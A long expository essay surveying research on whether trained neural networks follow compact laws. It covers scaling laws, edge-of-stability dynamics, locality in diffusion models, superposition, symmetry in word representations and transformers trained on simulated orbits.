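Many facts also follow from other facts. Halevy and colleagues describe a system that worked out which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis by combining two statements from the web, that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis. With 200 vegetables and 200 conditions, a table of every pair has 40,000 entries. If the effects all depend on ten nutrients, 2,000 entries linking vegetables to nutrients and 2,000 linking nutrients to conditions are enough. The rule for combining them reduces the number of entries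 by nine-tenths, but the remaining 4,000 can't be derived from the rule.

This floor does not prevent a network from having a compact law if the facts form a long table that a short mechanism reads. The law and the table are separate in the n-gram model, as they are in Newton's account of gravitation. The n-gram model's law is one line of division, and its table can have billions of rows.

This reply works only if the network looks up different facts by the same steps. It might find the capitals of France and Peru with one procedure that reads two different entries. If it has a separate mechanism for each country, there is no table to set aside, and describing how the network works means describing every mechanism. Intermediate cases are also likely. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but some are irregular, and a network could store "went" as a table entry or as a special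 case inside the rule.

Lillicrap and Kording draw a different line between principles and data. They count the architecture and the learning rule as principles, and the learned information as data that nobody can expect to compress. Their examples support this for what a network learns about balloons. But a network can also learn addition from data, and addition has a short rule.

### Training as a search for whatever works

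In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram suggests that training might produce a long mechanism even when the data and task are simple. He thinks training tries out complicated computations until it finds one whose results happen to fit, rather than constructing an orderly mechanism.

He bases this on models small enough to draw. One of them starts with a row of white cells that contains a single black cell. Each cell in the next row gets its colour from the three cells above it (the one directly above and its two neighbours), by one of two rules:

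- Under rule 4, it becomes black only if the cell directly above is black and both neighbours are white.
- Under rule 146, it becomes black if all three are black, or if the only black one is a neighbour.

Each position in each row has its own choice between these rules, which acts like a weight in a neural network. The task is to make these choices so that the black pattern dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly flips one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

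This simple search succeeds, and sometimes it finds a simple solution. Usually, though, the pattern is intricate, and Wolfram sees no identifiable mechanism in it. He notes that a person could solve the task by using rule 146 just once. Under rule 4, a lone black cell stays black indefinitely. Applying rule 146 to that cell at the required step turns it white, and the cells beside it, still under rule 4, stay white.

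In 50 steps, the pattern can spread over about 2,600 positions. Writing out an arbitrary choice of rule for every position takes about 2,600 bits, while naming one exceptional position takes about 12. Both kinds of solution meet the goal, so they get the same score. The search also keeps changes that make no difference, so useless complications can accumulate. In another model, Wolfram used the search to find arrangements that detect whether at least one of three inputs is black. It found some that worked, but they were larger than necessary.

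These models may exaggerate the disorder in neural networks. Engineers train networks by calculating which changes reduce the loss fastest, rather than by changing weights at random. Wolfram tried a similar method on a lifetime task, testing every possible single change and making the best one. Starting from a uniform arrangement, the search found a slow but "mechanical" solution. On another task, learning a function with sudden jumps, the same method got stuck from almost any starting point. He also trained an ordinary neural network with about 100 weights to compute such a function. It was close to the smallest network that could do so, but he still found it hard to tell how it worked.

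Wolfram attributes all this to computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can predict what a process will do faster than by running it step by step. He expects only limited pockets of machine learning to escape this, and concludes that there will be no traditional mathematical science of it.

But an irreducible process can have a very short law. If every cell in every row follows the same rule, eight bits specify the rule, one for each combination of three colours. Yet nobody knows how to predict the patterns that some of these rules produce without running them. Wolfram's model takes thousands of bits because every position can have a different rule. Irreducibility therefore limits shortcuts to the answer, while the length of the law depends on how often the same rule recurs. Shortcuts matter less for a trained network, because anyone can run it on an input in seconds, but researchers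 still lack a description shorter than the weights.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), Jamie Simon and thirteen co-authors see a mathematical science of deep learning emerging. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, describes how networks train, using aggregate quantities such as the average loss. Unlike many systems in nature, a network has known equations of motion, and researchers can record every weight at every moment. The difficulty is that billions of weights interact, so Simon and colleagues don't want a theory of everything in a network. They compare such a theory to a map as large as the world.

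One of their examples is the neural scaling law. The test loss is a network's average score on examples that it didn't train on. For networks of the same general design, it falls as a power of the number of weights N:

L(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log N, so the measurements lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The loss follows similar power laws in the amounts of training data and computation, each with its own constants.

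Two measurements determine both constants. Suppose a network with ten million weights has a loss of 4.0 bits per token, and one with a hundred million has a loss of 3.2. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies the loss by 0.8, so α = 0.097. The law predicts 2.56 bits for a billion weights and 2.05 for ten billion, before anyone has trained those networks. Engineers use such predictions to decide how to spend their computing budget.

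The formula can't hold at every size. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. The loss must therefore level off above zero, and a more complete formula would need a constant for the loss that remains.

The scaling law predicts how many bits it takes to correct the network's errors, but not which errors the network makes or how many bits it takes to describe the network itself.

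Nobody knows what sets the exponent α. Simon and colleagues list several proposals, including the number of dimensions along which the data vary and the way networks pack many features into fewer neurons. Another proposal attributes the law to a power law in the tasks themselves, and a simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that predicting text takes a great many separate pieces of knowledge, and that piece number k, in order of how often it is needed, comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network with room for the n most common pieces makes errors on the rest. Their combined frequency is

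Σₖ₌ₙ₊₁^∞ k^(−(1+α)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

If a network's capacity for knowledge grows in proportion to its number of weights, N, the loss falls as N^(−α). In this account, the network is a long list of unrelated items, and the two-constant law follows from how their frequencies decline. Training could therefore follow a compact law because the trained network has none. If one of the other proposals is right, the scaling law does not imply that the trained network lacks a compact law.

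### The edge of stability

Another law describes how the weights move. In gradient descent, the basic method of training, each step changes a weight θ by the slope of the loss times a number η, called the learning rate, in the downhill direction. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point is a simple bowl, sθ²/2, where the curvature s measures how steeply the sides rise. The slope is sθ, so one step gives

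θ_new = θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

The weight approaches the bottom only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature s to be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step carries the weight across the bottom and leaves it 10 per cent closer. At 21, each step leaves it 10 per cent further away, and after 50 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 117.

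A real network has a separate curvature for every direction in which its weights can move together. Sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. When a typical network trains on all its examples at every step, its sharpness rises gradually, then settles near 2/η, the limit for a simple bowl. Simon and colleagues show this for three architectures trained at various learning rates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

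Training can continue after the sharpness passes the limit of 2/η, contrary to the simple calculation, because the bowl's curvature varies from place to place. Let x be the position along the steepest direction and u the position along another, with the loss equal to s(u)x²/2. The slope along u is then s′(u)x²/2, so each step moves u towards smaller s, and moves it further as the oscillation in x grows. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, and the sharpness can rise again. Damian and colleagues worked this out for general losses in 2022, and Simon and colleagues report that predictions from this line of work closely match how the weights of real networks move.

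The theory doesn't explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and researchers have yet to extend it fully to other training methods, including those that use a small batch of examples at each step. Within its range, though, it is a good example of a compact law. Doubling the learning rate halves the sharpness at which training settles, regardless of what is in the photographs, so we can't use the sharpness to learn how the network tells cats from lorries.

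Some results in learning mechanics concern what a network learns, but only for very simple networks. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions. In the smallest example, the network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and training must bring their product w to a target strength s. If the weights start equal and the steps are very small, w grows at the rate 2w(s − w). Starting from 0.001, w reaches half its final value at time 3.5 if s = 1, and at time 23 if s = 0.1. A network with many such components therefore learns the strong ones first. Networks with nonlinear functions also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but there is no general theory yet of which functions they learn first.

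### Physics, biology and the missing theory of data

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will become the physics of neural networks, and mechanistic interpretability their biology. They describe interpretability as largely qualitative so far, and think this is natural because functions that are meaningful to humans are hard to describe mathematically. Their example is the difficulty of writing down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels.

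That remark is close to the view of Lillicrap and Kording, but Simon and colleagues don't claim that the mechanisms inside networks are irreducible. They leave open whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity and whether this produces the circuits that interpretability researchers find. If so, a law of training could explain why a network's mechanisms have short descriptions. They also cite evidence that networks with different architectures and training data develop similar internal representations, increasingly so as they get larger, although this apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Shared mechanisms would be encouraging, because features common to many networks should be simpler to describe than any one network. But networks can also develop similar representations because they have memorised the same facts, such as that balloons are made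 of rubber.

Some critics say that capable people have looked for a theory for decades and would have found one by now if one existed. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that they allow quick experiments, and that established sciences also took decades to develop. Critics also object that existing theory covers only primitive networks, and Simon and colleagues concede that reaching language models will take considerable time. Theories of separate parts are already useful. One gives a rule for adjusting the learning rate as networks get wider, so engineers can tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

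Others object that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients can't capture it. Simon and colleagues answer that networks need a psychology as well as a physics and a biology, and that interpretability, as the biology, can connect the other two. They also consider that AI might work out the theory before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved during any period of rapid progress, and they argue that a theory humans can read would help people oversee AI systems.

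The objection closest to the argument about stored facts is that the field needs a theory of data, not of learning. Simon and colleagues say that it needs both, and they include the theory of data in their project. In one of their examples, the scaling law, the form is the same for many networks, but the exponent probably depends largely on structure in the training data. Nobody can yet calculate the exponent for realistic networks without training some first. A theory of data might supply it by describing how quickly facts become rarer. The theory wouldn't have to list the facts, so it could succeed even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that the facts themselves don't compress.

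## Whether locality, symmetry, low order and separate scales appear inside trained networks

Researchers can check whether trained networks have the four properties that shorten physical laws without a complete theory of data. A network's function can have any of these properties even if its mechanism does not. For example, an image generator could apply the same rule to every part of a picture, while its weights implement that rule through many unrelated steps.

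### Predicting generated images from local rules

The most precise evidence for locality and symmetry comes from the input-output behavior of small image generators. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) used a formula based on these two properties to predict the individual images that trained networks produce.

To train a diffusion model, a program shrinks the pixel values of each training image y by a factor a and adds noise with variance 1 − a². As a falls from 1 to 0, the image turns into static. The network learns to reverse this by estimating how to move each pixel of a noisy image x to make the image more probable. For a finite set of training images, the best possible answer is known exactly:

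s(x) = Σ_y W(y|x) (ay − x) / (1 − a²)

Each training image y pulls x towards itself with a strength W, the softmax of −|x − ay|²/2(1 − a²), where 1 − a² is the noise variance. Suppose there are two training images, at squared distances of 10 and 12 from x. The nearer image has a weight of 0.88 when the noise variance is 0.5, and 0.99995 when it is 0.1. As the variance falls, this weight quickly approaches 1, and the process ends with an exact copy of the nearer image.

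A network that learned this formula perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models create new ones, so they must depart from the formula. Kamb and Ganguli propose that convolutional networks do so in two ways. The movement of each pixel depends only on a square patch around it, which is locality, and the same rule applies at every position, which is symmetry under shifts. The best answer within these limits is

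sᵢ(x) = Σ_p W(p|x near i) (ap₀ − xᵢ) / (1 − a²)

where p runs over all patches at all positions in the training images, and p₀ is the central pixel of p. Distant parts of the picture can now move towards patches from different training images. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel has the colour of the central pixel of whichever training patch best matches its surroundings.

In the simplest case, the training set is one black image and one white image. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the formula can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. These pictures include vertical stripes at least two pixels wide and a vast number of other patterns.

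Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They took the patch size at each stage from the networks. They tested two convolutional architectures, ResNet and UNet, on small images of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median agreement r², where 1 is a perfect match, was as follows:

| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
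|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90, without the symmetry |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher values for the best network on clothes (0.94) and objects (0.95). The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

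The symmetry is only approximate. Networks usually pad an image with zeros, which makes the output near the edges depend on position, and the formula has to account for this. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead, both the formula and the networks trained on digits produced images more like textures. The UNet trained on faces departed further from symmetry. A version of the formula that takes patches only from the same position predicted its images better, probably because eyes and mouths are in similar places throughout the CelebA set.

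The theory also works less well for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another directly. For one such network trained on CIFAR10, the theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. Where the theory predicted a mosaic, the network often produced a coherent object, which the local formula can't do.

Like the n-gram model, the theory consists of a short rule and a long table, which here contains every training patch. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the formula has to compare about 51 million patches. Storing the images without compression takes 1.2 billion bits, whereas a network with ten million 16-bit weights takes up 160 million, so the network couldn't store the whole table. It must produce nearly the same images by some other computation. Kamb and Ganguli derived the theory without examining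 the weights, and it doesn't describe that computation.

### Whether the data or the architecture makes networks local

Engineers build locality and symmetry into convolutional networks, so finding either in their output may reveal little about learning. But for image diffusion models, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images, not from convolution. Their evidence is that the best linear denoiser, which estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of noisy ones, is local in a similar way to deep networks.

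A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of brightness variations falls with frequency k as 1/k², which was nearly true of the photographs from the New Jersey park. The best linear denoiser then multiplies each variation by 1/(1 + ℓ²k²), where ℓ is proportional to the noise level. Each denoised pixel is therefore a weighted average of pixels, with weights that fade over a distance of about ℓ, so halving the noise halves the distance. This agrees with Kamb and Ganguli's observation that the patches shrink as the noise disappears, and it requires no convolution.

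Lukoianov and colleagues found that the neighbourhoods were very different for specialised sets of images, where the neighbourhoods resembled the main patterns of joint variation in the data. They also used the correlations to build a formula that matched a deep diffusion model better than earlier hand-designed formulas. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found a local bias across various architectures.

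Kamb and Ganguli's results partly support this. Their ResNet can't use anything outside a 17 × 17 window at any one stage, so its architecture forces it to be local. Their UNet can use the whole image, yet the local and symmetric formula predicts its output well on three of the four sets of images. The UNet drops the symmetry only on faces, where position matters. Architecture and data can also work together. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks adapt to the spatial scale of a local target function, which makes that function much easier to learn.

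If the structure in these networks comes mainly from the data, they support the view that trained networks inherit structure from the world. But the evidence so far comes mostly from images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, where a patch of a few pixels can contain a whole eye.

### Superposition

Locality in physics refers to distance in space, but the neurons in an ordinary layer have no natural positions. The nearest equivalent for a network's mechanisms is that each concept or skill depends on only a few components. If so, researchers could describe one part of a network without describing the rest.

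Individual neurons often fail this test because they respond to many unrelated inputs. One explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that represents a text x inside a language model. Each zᵢ measures how strongly a feature, such as a mention of cats, is present, and each aᵢ is a direction in the space of those lists. If there are more features than neurons, which is called superposition, the directions can't all be perpendicular and the features can't each have their own neuron.

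Two neurons, for example, can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. When the first two features are both present, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. More neurons provide much more room for features, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

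Under superposition, a simple structure may still exist in other variables, much as a photograph's pixels can be shuffled and put back in order. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that under a natural version of the hypothesis, only one set of features fits. If language models meet the proof's assumptions, there is a correct choice of variables to look for. But the paper acknowledges that someone could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

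### Skills that share neurons

If skills occupied separate neurons, engineers could remove one skill and keep another by deleting the right neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this first on small networks with an artificial task. The input has 18 task bits, divided into six groups of three, and six control bits that select among the groups. The network must output whether an odd number of the selected task bits are on. One combined skill uses the first three groups and another uses the last three. They share no task bits, so a network could compute them with separate neurons.

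The trained networks often did not fully separate the two skills. The researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, then briefly retrained the network on that skill. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, the network could often still perform part of the second. How entangled the skills were depended on the random seed, and some networks separated them cleanly.

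The task doesn't require this entanglement. When the researchers trained the networks further on the first skill, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, they could delete more neurons and the second skill disappeared permanently. Further training could therefore produce a less entangled mechanism, but nothing in the original training favoured it.

In a similar experiment, Michaud and colleagues tried to keep only the ability to predict Python code in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They deleted the neurons estimated to matter least for Python and, in a separate test, deleted neurons at random. After moderate retraining, both versions performed equally well, so the model doesn't seem to have a distinct set of Python neurons, or at least this method doesn't find one. Michaud and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated method might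 find one. Retraining may also have rebuilt some of what the deletions destroyed.

Entangled skills can still have short descriptions. Deleting neurons from a network with 2,400 hidden neurons that recognised all ten digits, and retraining what remained, produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that still recognised the even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Michaud and colleagues hope that what a network computes on any one task will reduce to something simple, even if what it computes across all tasks does not. They leave open whether the abilities of large models come from many separate circuits or from a single unified algorithm. Shared neurons are compatible with both, because superposition allows separate circuits to use the same neurons.

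### The same skull from two networks

Symmetry in a network's function doesn't guarantee symmetry in its mechanism either. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's response to every possible input, and the researchers can display each hidden neuron's activity as a picture too.

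The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites among 15 pictures and a program mutated the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons and connections. To make the second, the researchers rewrote the evolved network in layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

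The skull is nearly the same on the left and the right, so f(−x, y) ≈ f(x, y). In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and distinct neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The layered version of this network contains only 24 different neuron patterns. The network trained by gradient descent has many more, and seems to have no symmetric representation of the skull in any of its 12 hidden layers, although the two sides match in its output.

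A simple way to build in the symmetry is to use a neuron that computes e^(−x²), which gives the same result for x and −x. If the later neurons receive x only through this neuron, the picture stays symmetric whatever their weights are, and both halves share one description. A network can also draw the two halves separately, with many weights adjusted until the halves match. Changing a weight in such a network usually breaks the match.

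Kumar and colleagues varied the weights of an evolved network and a trained one, one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could move the mouth up or down or make the skull wink, and the image still looked like a skull. Changes to single weights in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one idea into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another.

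Kumar and colleagues tested whether the order is there but in different variables, as with superposition. They looked at combinations of neurons as well as single ones, and moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The disorder remained, as it did when they used only ReLU neurons. These checks make it less likely that a simple change of variables would reveal hidden order, though they don't exclude more complicated ones or every simple one.

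The comparison also doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause. Picbreeder's visitors had selected symmetric pictures long before any picture looked like a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm tried to reproduce Picbreeder images without visitors' guidance, and it produced larger networks than the originals. Aiming directly at a target may therefore matter more than the method of adjusting weights.

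One skull is also a poor test of what large models learn, since nothing in the task rewards a network for using the same computation on both sides. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might unify the two halves, but they had not tried it. Their evidence for language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three, two and four pieces of stationery in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the items were farm birds. GPT-4 gets the farm bird sum right. These few answers suggest that GPT-3 used separate procedures for the two sums, but GPT-4 could still be using separate procedures that both give the right answer.

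Still, the skull is a clear example of a simple function with a complicated mechanism, which the simplicity bias described earlier would not prevent.

### Circles of months

Symmetry appears in how language models represent certain words. The vectors for the twelve months form a circle, and those for historical years lie along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to a symmetry in text.

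They start with word embedding models, which give each word a vector based only on which words occur near one another. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The overlap between the two words' vectors then approximates

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)]

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

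For two months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January relates to March much as June relates to August. A table of associations between twelve months has 78 distinct entries, but this symmetry reduces them to seven, one for each gap from zero to six months. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, so month number m has the coordinates

a₁cos(2πm/12), a₁sin(2πm/12), a₂cos(4πm/12), a₂sin(4πm/12), …

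The first two coordinates place the months around a circle, and the others add ripples to it. In the text of Wikipedia, the association fades roughly exponentially with the gap. The sizes of the waves then depend on a single number σ, the time over which the association fades, measured in half-years:

aₙ ∝ 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²)

If σ is 1, the second and third pairs of waves are about a half and a third as large as the first. σ alone therefore determines the approximate shape of the whole arrangement. A similar formula covers historical years, except that the curve doesn't close because years don't recur in a cycle. For the 48 contiguous American states, the main patterns are waves that vary slowly across the map.

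Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings, in larger text embedding models and inside language models. When they erased the months' associations with one another from the Wikipedia statistics, the eleven months tested (all but May) still formed a circle in the correct order. Other words supply the missing information. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of such seasonal words restored the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

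Here the network inherits a symmetry from its data, and the resulting description is very short. But the proofs cover word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector, whereas a language model adjusts its representations to the context. For instance, when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain how.

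The saving is also much smaller for the vocabulary as a whole. With 25,000 words, the table of associations has about 312 million distinct entries. Giving each word a vector of 1,000 numbers summarises the table in 25 million numbers, a twelvefold reduction. Months, years and places have symmetries that shorten the description further, as may colours and ages, but most words don't belong to sets like these. The circle also doesn't show whether the network uses one rule to count forward from any month or stores a separate answer for each.

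### Whether networks learn low orders first

The theory of the months uses only pairs of words. For continuous variables, a quadratic Hamiltonian likewise contains only the information in means and pair correlations. Batterman and Woodward discuss a conjecture, the distributional simplicity bias, that networks learning to classify first use differences in the means of the inputs, then pair correlations, and only later correlations among three or more inputs.

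*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) gives an informal reason for this order. Expanding the loss L as a power series in the inputs and averaging over the data gives

average loss = L₀ + Σ LᵢE[xᵢ] + (1/2!) Σ LᵢⱼE[xᵢxⱼ] + (1/3!) Σ LᵢⱼₖE[xᵢxⱼxₖ] + …

where E stands for the average and the coefficients are derivatives of the loss. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, products of many inputs tend to be small, but there are many such products. When these effects roughly cancel, the factorials decide which terms matter. The sixth-order term has a factor of 1/720, compared with 1/2 for the second-order term. As the network learns, its derivatives come to match patterns in the data, and the higher terms grow one after another.

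*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) reports this order in networks trained to separate two artificial classes. The networks learned differences in the classes' means first, then in their pair correlations, then in their higher-order correlations. The paper also shows that networks learn the higher-order differences much faster if these are linked to lower-order ones, as in the staircase functions described earlier. For language models, Karkada and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which the models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones.

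Networks also use higher-order correlations. Means and pair correlations sometimes carry no information about the answer, as with the product of 20 inputs described earlier. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) studied such a task, where the two classes had identical means and pair correlations. A statistical model of the network that used only these did no better than chance, but with third-order correlations added, it did almost as well as the network.

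In *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023), the useful information was in correlations of fourth and higher order. The number of examples networks needed to learn it grew roughly as the square of the number of inputs, so a thousand inputs required on the order of a million examples. Models with random, fixed weights in every layer but the last needed far more examples.

Learning low-order functions first can help a network learn high-order ones. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks to compute whether an odd number of 16 selected bits were on. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the answer is given by a product of degree 16. None of 40 networks learned the task from two billion examples of it alone. When the training data also included the same problem for each of four groups of four bits, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers succeeded within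 the same number of examples.

The first hidden layer probably computes the product for each group, and the second multiplies the four results. The complete function has degree 16, but each step would have degree 4. So a network can compute a high-order function with a simple mechanism. This fits the argument about functions built from small parts better than the argument that Hamiltonians have low degree. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't claim equally strong effects for real data.

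### Few directions in weight space

Physicists find separate scales by checking which parameter combinations affect large-scale predictions. In a network, these parameters are the weights. Quinn and colleagues include a neural network among their examples of sloppy models.

Part of this sloppiness follows from how networks work. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Each such neuron therefore adds at least one combination of weight changes that has no effect. The number of examples also limits how many combinations can matter. If a network with a million weights produces one number for each of 1,000 examples, at least 999,000 of the Fisher information matrix's million eigenvalues are zero, even if the network has memorised every answer.

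A wide range among the nonzero eigenvalues doesn't imply a short mechanism either. A model could store the answers to 20 unrelated questions, with one weight for each answer. If each question comes up half as often as the one before, and the answers are equally sensitive to their weights, each eigenvalue is half the previous one. The largest is then about 500,000 times the smallest, and the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as in a typical sloppy model. Yet the mechanism is a list of 20 separate answers. The eigenvalues reflect how often each question comes up, not whether the answers follow from a common rule.

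The path that weights follow during training could also need a long description, even if it stayed close to a few directions. For example, the straight line from a network's starting weights to its final weights has only one dimension, but specifying its direction takes as many numbers as there are weights.

One direction in a network's weights can also contain an entire skill. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* examines task arithmetic, in which engineers train a model further on a task and subtract its old weights from its new ones. They can add the difference to the original model, or combine it with the differences for other tasks. The thesis finds that distinct directions in the weights of large pretrained models correspond to localised, task-specific parts of their function. Skills that share neurons, as in the experiments by Michaud and colleagues, might therefore still be separable as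 directions. But adding a direction to the weights doesn't explain how the network performs the task, which may involve many steps.

Networks may have a clearer separation of scales in time. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) considers networks that learn many skills, some needed much more often than others in the training data. The weights that help with common skills change faster, so the network may finish learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next. If so, researchers can describe how the network learns each skill almost independently of the others. The paper presents this as speculation for networks that must also discover the features they need, though a simple model with separate skills predicted when a two-layer network acquired each one.

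This separation is probably strongest for the most common skills. Suppose the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−1.5), and the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The second skill then takes 2.8 times as long to learn as the first, but the 101st takes only 1.5 per cent longer than the 100th. Hundreds of rarer skills would be learned at almost the same time.

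Even a perfect separation in time would not simplify the description of a trained network as it does in physics. The diffusion equation can leave out most details of the rule by which particles hop, because those details stop mattering as the particles spread out. But a network that finishes learning a common skill before moving on to a rare one keeps both, so a complete description of the trained network has to include both.

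## What networks trained on data from known physical laws have learned

Newton's law describes how planets orbit a star, so researchers can train a network on simulated orbits and check whether it finds that law. They can't do the same with photographs or text, because nobody has a compact law for them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran this check on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They compare the problem to the step from Kepler, who predicted orbits from geometric patterns, to Newton, who explained them by a force.

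Each simulated solar system had one star and up to ten planets, which didn't affect one another. The network had 109 million weights and trained on ten million such systems, or 20 billion tokens. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

The network predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to reach here, because repeating a planet's last position gives at least 0.998. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this method, and about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

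### The inductive bias probe

Predicting orbits accurately doesn't show that the network uses Newton's law, since Kepler's ellipses can do the same. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network new tasks with few examples to test its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data. Someone who knows mechanics and sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will first try to explain them by masses, positions and velocities. If the network has a Newtonian world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and rules of the system that generated its data, it should extrapolate in the same way.

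The test is simplest for a system with a few distinct states. In one example, a walker moves along a line with five positions, starting at the first. The network learns to predict the next move from the previous ones. The state is the walker's position, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay" end in the same state.

The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, which means training it a little further on them. They do this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time. Let m(x) be a fine-tuned network's answer for a new sequence x. The two measures are

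R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′)] when x and x′ end in the same state

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′)] when they end in different states

R-IB is high if the network gives similar outputs for inputs that share a state, and D-IB is high if it gives different outputs for inputs with different states. A network that always outputs 1 has a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB. The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

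With five positions, the transformer always predicted a legal next move but scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on the board game Othello. The transformer chose legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the test, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer that had never seen the game. The trained network had still learned something about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to report which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which they didn't need to tell apart to predict a legal move.

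Orbits have infinitely many states, so for them the probe measures degrees of similarity. An orbit's state consists of two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 values of a different weighted sum of these six numbers. For many pairs of inputs, they measured how similar the network's predictions were, then did the same for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The two measurements agreed poorly. The network could make quite different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and much the same prediction for orbits in unrelated states.

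### Five formulas for one force

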